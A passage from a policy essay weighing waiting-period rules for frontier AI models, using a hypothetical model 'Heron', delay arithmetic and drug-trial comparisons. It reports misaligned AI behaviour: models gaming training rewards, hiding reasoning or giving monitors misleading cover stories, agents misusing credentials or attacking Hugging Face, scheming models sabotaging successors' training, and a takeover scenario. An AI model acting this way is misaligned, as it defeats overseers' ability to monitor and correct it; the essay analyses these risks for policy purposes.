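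Delay also has costs. If Heron would bring its users $10 million of benefits a day, a 50-day delay would cost them $500 million. Even if the fault certainly exists and the delay brings the largest gain in the table, catching the fault would have to prevent about $1.7 billion of harm for the delay to break even. If there were only a 10% chance that Heron had such a fault, the figure would be about $17 billion. These numbers are invented, but the calculation suggests that a long minimum makes sense only for models that could do catastrophic harm.

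The calculation assumes that staff would never find the fault after release, when the developer could still limit the damage. It also leaves out the extra risk of theft and misbehaviour during those 50 days, and the attacks that software maintainers could have prevented with earlier access.

### Which Heron, and how much use?

A law that sets a minimum period of internal deployment has to define the model it applies to, and weekly checkpoints make this difficult. SB 53 leaves developers to explain when they have changed a model enough to need a new report. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write criteria within 180 days (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. A week of extra training could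 alter Heron's behaviour without changing how it is deployed.

Drafters could avoid part of the problem by comparing each candidate for release with the version that began the required period, instead of with the previous week's version, so that small changes are counted together. They could also set two periods, such as 90 days for Heron in all its versions and 14 days for the exact version to be released. A developer that changed Heron every week would have to stop making changes two weeks before release. Fixing a fault on day 85 would delay release by nine days, whereas restarting the full period would delay it by 85.

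Legislators must also choose whether to set the minimum in days or in amount of use. In the earlier example, a company with 5,000 staff would have 45 million interactions in 90 days. A company with 50 staff would have 450,000, fewer than the larger company has in a single day. If the law required 45 million interactions from both, the smaller company would need nearly 25 years.

A developer could also inflate a count of use by having agents send Heron millions of trivial requests overnight. A better measure would also cover variety, such as how many teams used the model, what kinds of work they used it for, how many long sessions it completed, and which tools it had. A small developer could make up part of the shortfall in use by replaying recorded work or hiring paid evaluators. These do not fully replace staff use, but they would produce more evidence than light use by a small staff.

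### Who watches, who decides and who is exempt?

The law would need to specify the monitoring duty in as much detail as the time limit. At a minimum, developers would have to record which version produced each incident and how many sessions that version had run. The duty should also cover evaluations, where Anthropic's monitoring had fallen short. Developers should name someone who can stop the work when an alert comes in.

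Someone also has to decide whether Heron has passed. If the law requires only that 90 days go by, this just means checking the date, and the developer can release a model with a serious known fault on day 91. If the law requires a satisfactory result, the developer could judge its own evidence, or a regulator could approve each release, which amounts to licensing. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who already calls the much looser White House arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

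The FRONTIER Act offers a middle course. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to judge whether the very largest developers manage catastrophic risks well enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh them. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet this standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make. This would give it a reason to report problems. The same organisations could review the evidence from a period of internal deployment, although few people outside the companies may have the skills to do this at first.

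Urgent fixes need an exemption. If outsiders discover that a released model leaks passwords, a 90-day wait for a corrected version would prolong the harm. The law could let a developer release a narrow fix at once and submit its evidence within a few days. It should also let developers return to any version that was already public, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The exemption would have to exclude new capabilities, or developers might label ordinary upgrades as security fixes.

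Thresholds can spare small firms, but the existing ones would also exempt a well-funded company that kept all its models to itself and sold nothing. SB 53's main duties, including the duty to report on internal use, depend on revenue. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold, but a company would need both more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development to be covered, so one with no sales would still be exempt. Spending alone would be a better test for a rule about internal use.

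The same bill would let officials raise its threshold for computing power but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, more of those models will fall outside the rule.

Open-weight developers are the hardest case. They can't recall a model after release, so they have the most to gain from finding faults beforehand, but many are small and have few staff to find them. They could offer the model through an interface before publishing the weights, which would bring in outside users while the developer could still withdraw it. An internal-first rule would delay this until the internal period ended. The White House framework excludes open models, but Nolan reports that even this exclusion worries some smaller developers, because customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

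### How drug trials set their length

Drug regulators also require evidence before a product reaches the public, and keeping a drug in the laboratory for 90 days would not satisfy them. Before a trial begins, its designers write down the main outcome they will measure, called the endpoint, and how many patients they need. They also set stopping rules, which specify the results that would end the trial early because the drug is clearly harmful or effective. In many large trials, an independent committee sees the interim results and can recommend a halt.

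Fixing these choices in advance prevents a company from choosing afterwards whichever measure looks best. It also limits the errors caused by repeated checking. Researchers who test a useless drug once at the usual 5% significance level have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has an effect. If they test at five evenly spaced points during the trial and stop at the first apparent success, the chance rises to about 14%.

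Heron's developer could likewise base the length of its internal period on the evidence it needs. Suppose the period ends when the developer is 95% confident that Heron uses credentials without permission in fewer than one session in a million, and staff run 100,000 agent sessions a day. If the monitors catch every case, the developer needs about 3 million sessions with no cases, which takes 30 days. With one case, it needs about 4.7 million sessions, or 48 days, and with two, 6.3 million, or 63 days. The plan would have to state in advance how many extensions it allowed and tighten the limits to match, because a developer that kept extending the period until the results were good enough would pass too many unsafe models.

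Trials also compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A developer could similarly send each staff request at random to Heron or its predecessor. Staff would not need to know which model had answered. This would provide the control group that the evidence on Mythos Preview lacks, and show whether a fault was new.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. Unlike a drug in a trial, Heron may change every week and could help to develop its successor. People who join a trial also consent to its risks, but Hugging Face had not consented to any when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

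Drug trials involve people outside the company well before approval. Early trials often use a few dozen healthy volunteers, and later ones give the drug to hundreds or thousands of patients under supervision, because healthy volunteers can't show how well it treats the disease. An internal-first rule for AI would lengthen the equivalent of the early stage and delay the later ones. Drug regulation is therefore a better model for a staged rollout with evidence required at each step than for a long period of use by staff alone.

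### Sitting out the days

A company could obey a bare internal-first rule and learn almost nothing. It could give Heron to ten employees for light office work, never read the logs, and release it on day 91. It could also begin the required period with an early, weak checkpoint.

Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of varied use, monitoring and a written analysis of every serious incident. But those conditions would then provide most of the benefit, and lawmakers could impose them without a fixed period. A developer that met them in 40 days would have to wait another 50 in case other problems appeared.

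A minimum period of internal deployment is still useful for catching faults that depend on elapsed time. Some may appear only when an agent has worked on one project for weeks or has built up a long memory file, and running more agents at once will not reveal them sooner. People also need time to read what the monitors flag and decide what it means. Both are reasons for a short minimum alongside the evidence requirements, but without dated records of incidents, a legislature has little basis for choosing its length.

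## Should a model be tested before staff may use it?

Keeping a much stronger model out of AI research while testers study it is a sensible precaution, though a wait of up to 90 days would probably slow AI progress by only a few months. Supporters of a testing-first rule want testers to find faults before the model gets access to valuable systems, and they also want to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. A rule can achieve one aim and largely miss the other, depending on which uses it blocks and what the developer does during the wait.

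### Four versions of the wait

Amodei set out the best-known version of this proposal on 30 November 2026. AI companies have used models to improve other models for years, for example to write code that filters training data. A future model, however, might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should do it. To separate the two, the proposed law would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using significantly more capable models to help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

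Anthropic is trying a shorter wait itself. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Safety and security staff can still use it then. Anthropic calls this an experiment, so it could lengthen the wait or drop it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei says "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

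annawang's design blocks more. Before staff may use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer must file its hash with an auditor and wait. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the weights. Changing even one weight would produce a different string, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one the developer filed, without holding a copy that somebody could steal. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because the faults of more capable models may take longer to appear, especially in swarms of agents, very long tasks and models with memories.

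In an emergency, annawang's auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage that a newly trained one could stop. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that publishes Lifland's work, has suggested the longest wait. In the version annawang quotes, only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research.

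| Version | What it blocks | When the clock starts | Length | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much stronger model to improve future frontier models | After training | 60 to 90 days at first | Other parts of the law require risk assessments and testing |
| Anthropic's trial | The same, for its own models that advance the frontier | After training | 14 days | Safety and security staff may use the model |
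| annawang's design | All internal use except safety testing | When the auditor receives the hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Safety testing |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Any use in AI research | After training | Nine months | The quoted rule sets no tests |

Patel would start the clock at public release instead.

The testing duties in Amodei's outline are as important as the 90-day wait, because without them a developer could comply just by waiting. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test frontier models, and officials could block internal deployments that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

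Under annawang's design, the waits for different checkpoints can overlap. If Heron's developer submits a new checkpoint every week and the wait is ten days, staff can start using the day 0 checkpoint on day 10 and the day 7 checkpoint on day 17. From then on, their newest version is always between 10 and 17 days old. annawang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint but decided against it, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the halt, so capabilities could jump when training resumed.

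Any of these rules also needs a baseline for deciding which models are strong enough to require a wait. annawang would compare a new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. If the threshold were 5 points on a capability index and each new version of Heron gained 2, the third version would have to wait. Amodei's "significantly greater capabilities" would need a similar baseline.

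### Why a wait costs less than its length

During a wait, researchers carry on with the older model. Suppose that building the next generation takes *W* units of work, and that researchers complete *s*₁ units a day with the old model and *s*₂ with the new one. Without a wait, the job takes *W*/*s*₂ days. With a wait of *w* days, they complete *s*₁*w* units before they can switch to the new model, and the rest takes (*W* − *s*₁*w*)/*s*₂ days. The total is:

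*w* + (*W* − *s*₁*w*)/*s*₂ = *W*/*s*₂ + *w*(1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

The wait therefore adds *w*(1 − *s*₁/*s*₂) days.

If the next generation needs 360 units of work, and researchers complete 2 units a day with the old model and 3 with the new one, they finish in 120 days when they have the new model from the start. If they have to wait 60 days for it, they complete 120 units with the old model and need another 80 days for the remaining 240. The job then takes 140 days, so the 60-day wait adds only 20 days.

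The table gives the delay in days for other speeds.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 times | 10.5 | 45 | 67.5 |

Making staff wait to use a new model delays research only a little if the model is slightly better for research, but by most of the length of the wait if the model would cause a sudden acceleration. That suits the purpose of Amodei, who, in a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

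A company might accept a 14-day delay on its own but want a law that binds its rivals too before accepting 90 days. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a company that waits while its rivals don't loses less than five days per generation with a 14-day delay and a month with a 90-day delay.

The typical gain from one model to the next may still be small. Suppose the doubling in the speed of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic had come in four equal steps, one with each new model. Each step would have made progress about 19% faster, and a 60-day wait would have added nine or ten days to each generation.

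The formula holds only if building the next generation takes longer than the wait. If that generation needs just 90 units of work, researchers using the old model finish it in 45 days, before the 60-day wait ends. With the new model they would have finished in 30 days, so the wait delays them by 15 days, and the new model is not used to build its successor. If AI research became so fast that this happened every time, even a fixed 60-day wait would prevent each model from being used to build the next one.

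### How the delays add up

Every generation has to wait, so the delays can add up. Six generations that each lose 20 days lose 120 days in total. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project and, separately, Gould and Bostock have simulated the resulting delay to later milestones, which the table shows for each milestone.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
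|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The figures for automation come from Lifland and are medians of wide ranges. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model, and calls this generous. Amodei's version would cover only much stronger models, so developers could use small improvements immediately. The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that the wait applies throughout takeoff, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

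Gould and Bostock produced the superintelligence figures with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. Their broad agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation because an error in that model could affect both sets of results. In their simulations, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1 days. Two results can't establish a trend, but they suggest that longer waits produce somewhat less delay per day of waiting.

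The same modelling gives a much lower figure for Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model. Lifland estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Other research continues during the six weeks, whereas a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would affect every new model.

In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". That is a long time for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away. The modelled figure also leaves out what the company does with the time. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those repairs could be worth more than the two or three days.

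### Is 90 days long enough?

In September, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Gould and Bostock find that the waiting period would gain far less time than that. Their 126-day delay is about a third of a year, and the 37-day delay from a 14-day wait is about a tenth. If each day of waiting continued to add 2.1 days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days.

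Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland's group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. On that view, even the nine-month lag would be only a start.

Besides the wait, Amodei's outline would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a similar plan on the same day, in which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. A developer with good safeguards might proceed within a week, while one without them might wait years.

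Such a condition is closer to what people want from a testing-first rule than a waiting period is, but somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, and would rather cap the computing power that developers spend on AI research. A waiting period requires less judgement, because once officials have decided which models it covers, they mostly just have to check whether it has ended.

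A short wait may reveal many faults without slowing the field much. annawang's ten days would give testers ten times the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for its first review of Mythos Preview. Testers would need a longer wait to find faults that appear only after weeks of work on one project, unless they could simulate the earlier weeks.

### Checking that staff really wait

Filing a hash proves that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, but not that nobody used it afterwards. An auditor needs records from the servers that run the checkpoint to verify that, and the developer controls those servers.

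annawang's strict rule is easier to check because only safety testers may use the model. If the records show a request from anyone else, the developer has broken the rule. Amodei's version and Anthropic's trial restrict only work that improves future models, so an auditor also has to judge what the work was for. For example, an engineer might ask Heron on day 30 to speed up a program that loads data, which the research team then uses to train Heron's successor. Safety work raises the same difficulty. OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better after it misbehaved, but a model that remembers instructions better is also more useful for research.

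The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could settle some of these cases. They could read a sample of Heron's sessions and ask researchers how they used the results. They would probably notice if a whole team switched to Heron early, but they could easily miss one researcher who copied a few answers.

How much such a breach matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A waiting period can slow the loop without perfect compliance, because one researcher's use of Heron for an afternoon would barely change the speed of the research. But if Heron has a hidden goal, it could do damage in an afternoon of writing its successor's training tasks. Developers should therefore block the new model's access to training tasks and grading systems during the wait instead of relying on instructions to staff.

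A developer might also wrongly classify a model as too weak to be covered. annawang would impose a penalty if the developer later found that the model should have been covered, but does not specify its size. If the penalty were small, a company in a close race might prefer to pay it.

### What the company would learn later

Staff use of Mythos Preview exposed faults that testing had missed. A strict 90-day wait like annawang's postpones staff use, so if testing is a poor substitute for it, the wait would mostly delay the discovery of such faults.

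The narrower rule avoids much of this loss. It would give Heron's developer 70 days to find faults through ordinary staff use before allowing the more dangerous uses, in which Heron could influence its successor.

A law could combine the two rules by allowing only safety tests for the first ten days, then monitored use for ordinary work, and, from day 90, research on future models. On Heron's schedule, this would delay only the research. It would also stop a developer in more of a hurry from giving an untested model to its whole staff.

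Ordinary work might not reveal everything, since drafting contracts involves few of the long sessions on computing clusters that AI research requires. Safety researchers could partly make up for this by running similar experiments with the new model. From the first day, Anthropic's trial permits these experiments but also lets the model do security work, which could involve the kind of credentials that early versions of Mythos Preview misused. Testing the model in a sealed environment first would reduce that risk. annawang's emergency exception is safer in this respect because it covers only one checkpoint and one incident.

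Neither version helps much if the tests can't detect a well-hidden goal. A scheming model that behaved well for 90 days would then start work on its successor, and staff might trust it more because of its clean record.

### Would a wait hand an advantage to China?

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American waiting period would use up some of the country's lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. A five-month delay in automating white-collar work, Lifland's upper estimate, would use up most of a six-month lead or nearly half of a twelve-month one. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers also slowed down, as they probably would to the extent that they learn by imitating American models.

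Amodei's answer is to combine the wait with tighter controls on exports to China, while seeking cooperation on safety. The White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

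Lifland draws the opposite lesson from the same lead. If making AI safe takes many years, a country that is less than a year ahead can't gain enough time by slowing down on its own. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

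The objection about China is weak against a 14-day wait, since the modelled delay to superintelligence is only 37 days. It is much stronger against the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, which would be hard to sustain without an agreement covering both countries.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was already facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, many of them former allies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the opposite side of the debate and called it "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example because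 newcomers can't afford to comply.

The waiting period is an odd tool for that purpose. It is hardest on a company whose new model is far better than its last, and that company will often be the industry leader. A rival that was only catching up might not have to wait at all if officials measured "significantly greater capabilities" against the best model in the industry. But the rule would also delay a newcomer that overtook everyone, giving established companies up to 90 days to respond.

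The charge fits the rest of the plan better. Licensed testers, evaluators inside the company and officials who can block a model would bring costs and paperwork, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. Limiting the law to companies at or near the frontier would reduce this problem, though a small company might eventually reach the frontier. Some of Amodei's other requests wouldn't help a company seeking protection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and says that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm.

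Sacks had offered an alternative in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted to discipline developers through product liability instead of a system of official approval. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Under liability law, a company that fails to take reasonable care must compensate the people it harms. A developer that expected to pay for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would have a reason to test its models more carefully, without an official having to set a number of days.

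Liability works less well for the risk that the waiting period addresses. If a model helps build a dangerous successor inside the company, nobody has a claim until the successor hurts someone, and the harm could far exceed what the company could pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it is insufficient on its own.

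## Should the public get a model before it is used to build the next one?

If a developer keeps a model from the public because it can't control the model, it shouldn't use that model to build a more capable one. If the developer is worried only about what outside users would ask the model to do, the model may well be safer inside the company. Supporters of a public-first rule tend not to distinguish between these two cases.

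On 2 December 2026, Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, proposed amending Amodei's waiting period so that a developer would have to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He wants companies to make a model honest and helpful before they release it, and to build filters and monitors that stop people from using it for biological weapons or cyberattacks. He doesn't want them to release every model they train. The public version might also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for their own research while American companies waited out the 90 days.

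About a week earlier, Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, had proposed restricting companies' internal research to released models, with no minimum period. Brinton admits that this wouldn't slow AI development enough on its own. The rule is attractive because it is clear, wouldn't badly hurt the companies' revenue and would leave the United States ahead of China.

The two versions would delay Heron's successor by different amounts. A wait to use Heron delays the successor by less than the full length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the older model. The table assumes that Heron reaches the public on day 80 under every rule, and that researchers couldn't finish the successor before they were allowed to use Heron.

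| Rule | Day research use starts | Days added if Heron makes research 1.5 times as fast | Days added if twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brinton's | 80 | 23 | 35 |
| Amodei's, with a 90-day wait | 90 | 27 | 40 |
| Patel's | 170 | 53 | 80 |

At a delay of 53 days per generation, Patel's rule would use up a six-month lead over China in three to four generations, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The rule would also give Heron's developer a reason to rush its public safeguards, so the law would need to set a minimum standard for them.

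### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research

Patel's main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Using a model to build its successor is riskier than letting the public use it.
2. The problems a developer must solve to make public use safe are among those it must solve to make research use safe.
3. So a model that is unfit for the public is unfit for research.

A company might keep a model for research because it thinks the model is too dangerous to release. Patel compares this to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby.

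The conclusion follows from the claim about safeguards alone. If research requires every safeguard that public use requires, a developer that isn't ready for public use can't be ready for research. The claim about risk is meant to explain why research should require more safeguards.

### Is building a successor riskier than public use?

A public model can do harm on a huge scale, but the harm is often visible. A model that writes training tasks and grades the answers could pass a fault on to every later model, with far fewer people watching.

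*Beware delaying public deployment*, a note the AI Futures Project published in summer 2026, describes how using a model internally before releasing it could lead to an AI takeover. A company uses a model for research, and the model builds a much more capable successor, shaping its goals in the process. The company then releases the successor, which takes over if it wants to and can. A check before public release could come years too late, because by then the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape. In the group's fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned model builds a superintelligent successor in late 2027, and a descendant of that successor kills off humanity in 2030.

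Confining the research to one building might not help either. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development.

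These arguments are about models that can do most of the research themselves. The AI Futures note backs public release before research use "at least for models nearly or fully capable of automating AI R&D". The comparison is closer for weaker models. For example, Anthropic's models still needed people for the most important parts of training when METR studied them. If a model only fixes training code that people then review, but could guide a stranger through making a virus, it is probably more dangerous in public. The premise becomes more convincing as models improve at research, so a law could apply the rule only above a set level of research ability.

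### Misuse and misalignment need different safeguards

Two hypothetical versions of Heron have different faults. The first is loyal to its developer, but a patient stranger can trick it into helping with a weapon. The second is never tricked, but it has a hidden goal.

A developer can use a loyal model that can be jailbroken for research fairly safely, as long as no employee wants its help making a weapon and nobody steals the weights. If the model is released to the public, even a very low rate of successful jailbreaks could give strangers dangerous answers every day. A model with a hidden goal might serve the public for years without trouble and still do terrible damage if used for AI research.

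| Safeguard | For public use | For research use |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to tricks by hostile users | Essential | Useful against a rogue employee or a hijacked account |
| Filters on biology and hacking requests | Essential | Mostly unnecessary |
| Good responses to children and people in crisis | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Evidence that the model has no hidden goals | Important | Essential |
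| Monitors that catch a model acting against its instructions | Important | Essential |
| Locks on training tasks, grades and weights | Unnecessary | Essential |

The two lists overlap, but neither contains the other, so Patel's claim is too strong as it stands.

Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch a swarm of rogue agents inside the data centre. Those agents could poison the data used to train later models, or leave holes in the sandboxes for their successors to escape through. Patel considers this strictly worse, because the next model will be able to do everything people fear from the current one and more.

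How well a monitor's failure to catch misuse predicts its failure in research depends on why it failed. To catch misuse, a monitor has to infer a stranger's intentions from a few messages, and a biology student may ask the same question as a terrorist. In research, it can compare what the model did with what the researcher asked for, so it could be adequate there even if it is bad at catching misuse. But if it fails because the model hides its reasoning, it will fail at both. Research may even be harder to monitor, because a scheming model is trying to deceive the monitor, unlike a model that a user has tricked.

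Gioino reported Chan's complaint about missing internal safeguards. If Chan is right, companies don't hold research to the higher standard in practice. Patel could still be right about what research use needs, but a company could then be ready for public release with much of the work on internal safeguards still to do.

### Does the model actually have to be released?

Even if Patel's argument succeeds, it shows only that a model should be *fit* for release before it does research. A developer could meet that standard by proving its safeguards to a regulator, without releasing the model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants, some of whom have begun work at Anthropic, could examine research use directly, which the public can't. The case for requiring release therefore depends on what a period of public use would reveal and what outsiders would gain from having the model.

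AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay very convincing overall, but was less persuaded that a trouble-free public period would provide much evidence that a model is safe for research. There are good reasons for that doubt. If the public has a billion interactions a day with Heron for 90 days and a particular failure never appears, the developer can be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 30 billion interactions, but only for the kinds of interaction the public has. None of those users would have let Heron grade its successor, and a scheming model would have reason to behave until somebody did. If the public version also refuses to do frontier AI research, the 90 days would not test the work that the rule is meant to make safer.

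A bad public period is more informative than a good one. If Heron lies to customers about its work or breaks out of their sandboxes, it should not have access to training data. A law that only set a waiting period would still let it begin research on day 170, so the law would also have to specify which public failures keep a model out of research.

Ordinary use by staff can also provide evidence. The AI Futures note says that internal use may help a developer judge a model's alignment, but that the model should preferably work first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. A public-first rule allows this lower-stakes use because it only blocks using the model for AI research.

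### What outsiders would gain

Patel expects the rule to help developers improve alignment through experience, to get the public and governments to pay attention, to keep power from concentrating in the leading company, and to reduce the pressure to race.

Releasing the model first could plausibly help alignment because more people could study the model that will do the research. Outside safety researchers could also use it, rather than an older one, to automate their own work.

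Public awareness matters to Brinton, who hopes at least to witness an intelligence explosion if one happens. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the best models, and the AI Futures note considers this part of the reason nobody acts effectively. It also guesses that giving access to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. A company can impress the public without releasing a model, as Anthropic did when one of its mathematicians used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the company chooses what to demonstrate, and millions of users will also find things it would prefer to keep hidden.

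The effects on power and racing are harder to predict. Brinton thinks the gap between internal and public models intensifies the race unnecessarily. Rivals who can't see each other's best models might assume the worst and speed up. Releasing the model would reduce that uncertainty and give more people access to its abilities. But rivals could also use it for their own research, or train on its answers. The AI Futures note calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, because it brings dangerous models closer and leaves the leading developer less time for safety. An American law could forbid American rivals to use Heron for research during the 90 days, but it would do little to stop a Chinese developer with an account.

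Training the public version to refuse to help with frontier AI research would reduce the problem, and according to the note, Anthropic has begun to try this. But much technical safety research looks like frontier AI research, so Heron might also refuse to help outside safety researchers.

### The case against delaying release

The AI Futures note tentatively recommends against delaying a model's public release without also slowing its development and internal use. An internal-first rule directly conflicts with that recommendation because it delays only outsiders' access.

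The obvious objection to early public release is misuse. According to the note, the effect of delay on this danger depends on the time horizon. Over weeks or months, holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger. Over about one to five years, the effect is unclear, because release shows people the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer term, delay is likely to be harmful, because the worst threats may come from technologies that superintelligent systems invent, and coping with those will depend on how well society has handled AI up to then. The balance also varies by field. Defenders probably have a harder time in biology than in cybersecurity, but developers can make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders.

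The note also takes seriously a rival strategy, in which companies always keep public models well behind internal ones so that defenders stay as far ahead of attackers as possible. This would be expensive and require years of discipline. If a company then suddenly released a much stronger model, society would be less prepared than if it had encountered each improvement in turn.

The note argued that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos Preview soon after training because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That sets a high bar for delaying release. A model that is far from threatening civilisation can still help criminals break into thousands of companies, and Anthropic's partners were using the delay to repair important software. Giving defenders a short head start on such a model seems worthwhile, but it doesn't justify letting the model work on its successor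 in the meantime.

### Would companies stop releasing their best models?

Patel argues that the rule is becoming more necessary because companies will have less and less reason to release anything close to their best models. To release one, they have to build filters and interfaces, do legal work and train it in skills such as designing slides, none of which speeds up AI research. Releases may also provoke the public and the government if each new model threatens the jobs of another group of workers. A company that expects to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first also has less need for today's customers.

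AdamYedidia quotes a passage in which Patel supports this with a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, roughly a third of all use of Claude is Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The firm also estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude take more than 70% of the company's computing power. If the investor's estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic already uses more of its computing power for itself than for its customers.

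The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a commercial pressure to release models rather than hold them back. A new model earns high margins only until competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the time a company has to earn them. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might approve. As long as companies need customers to help pay for the next data centre, they will probably keep releasing their best models. Patel's forecast becomes more likely if investors are willing to fund research without sales.

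### Staff who would keep the strongest models inside

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the opposite conclusion from Patel. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Their accounts can establish that the debate is real, but not how many employees take each side.

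The sources' reasons support Patel's argument more than a policy of keeping models inside, because using a model for a company's own research doesn't make it any easier to control. The sources worried that models were becoming difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Models had learned to game the rewards used in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or gave human monitors a misleading cover story. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

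OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but this doesn't address what its staff do with a model before release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. That is a clear statement of the problem Patel raises, but Anthropic's own remedy, a 14-day wait before research use, doesn't require it to release anything.

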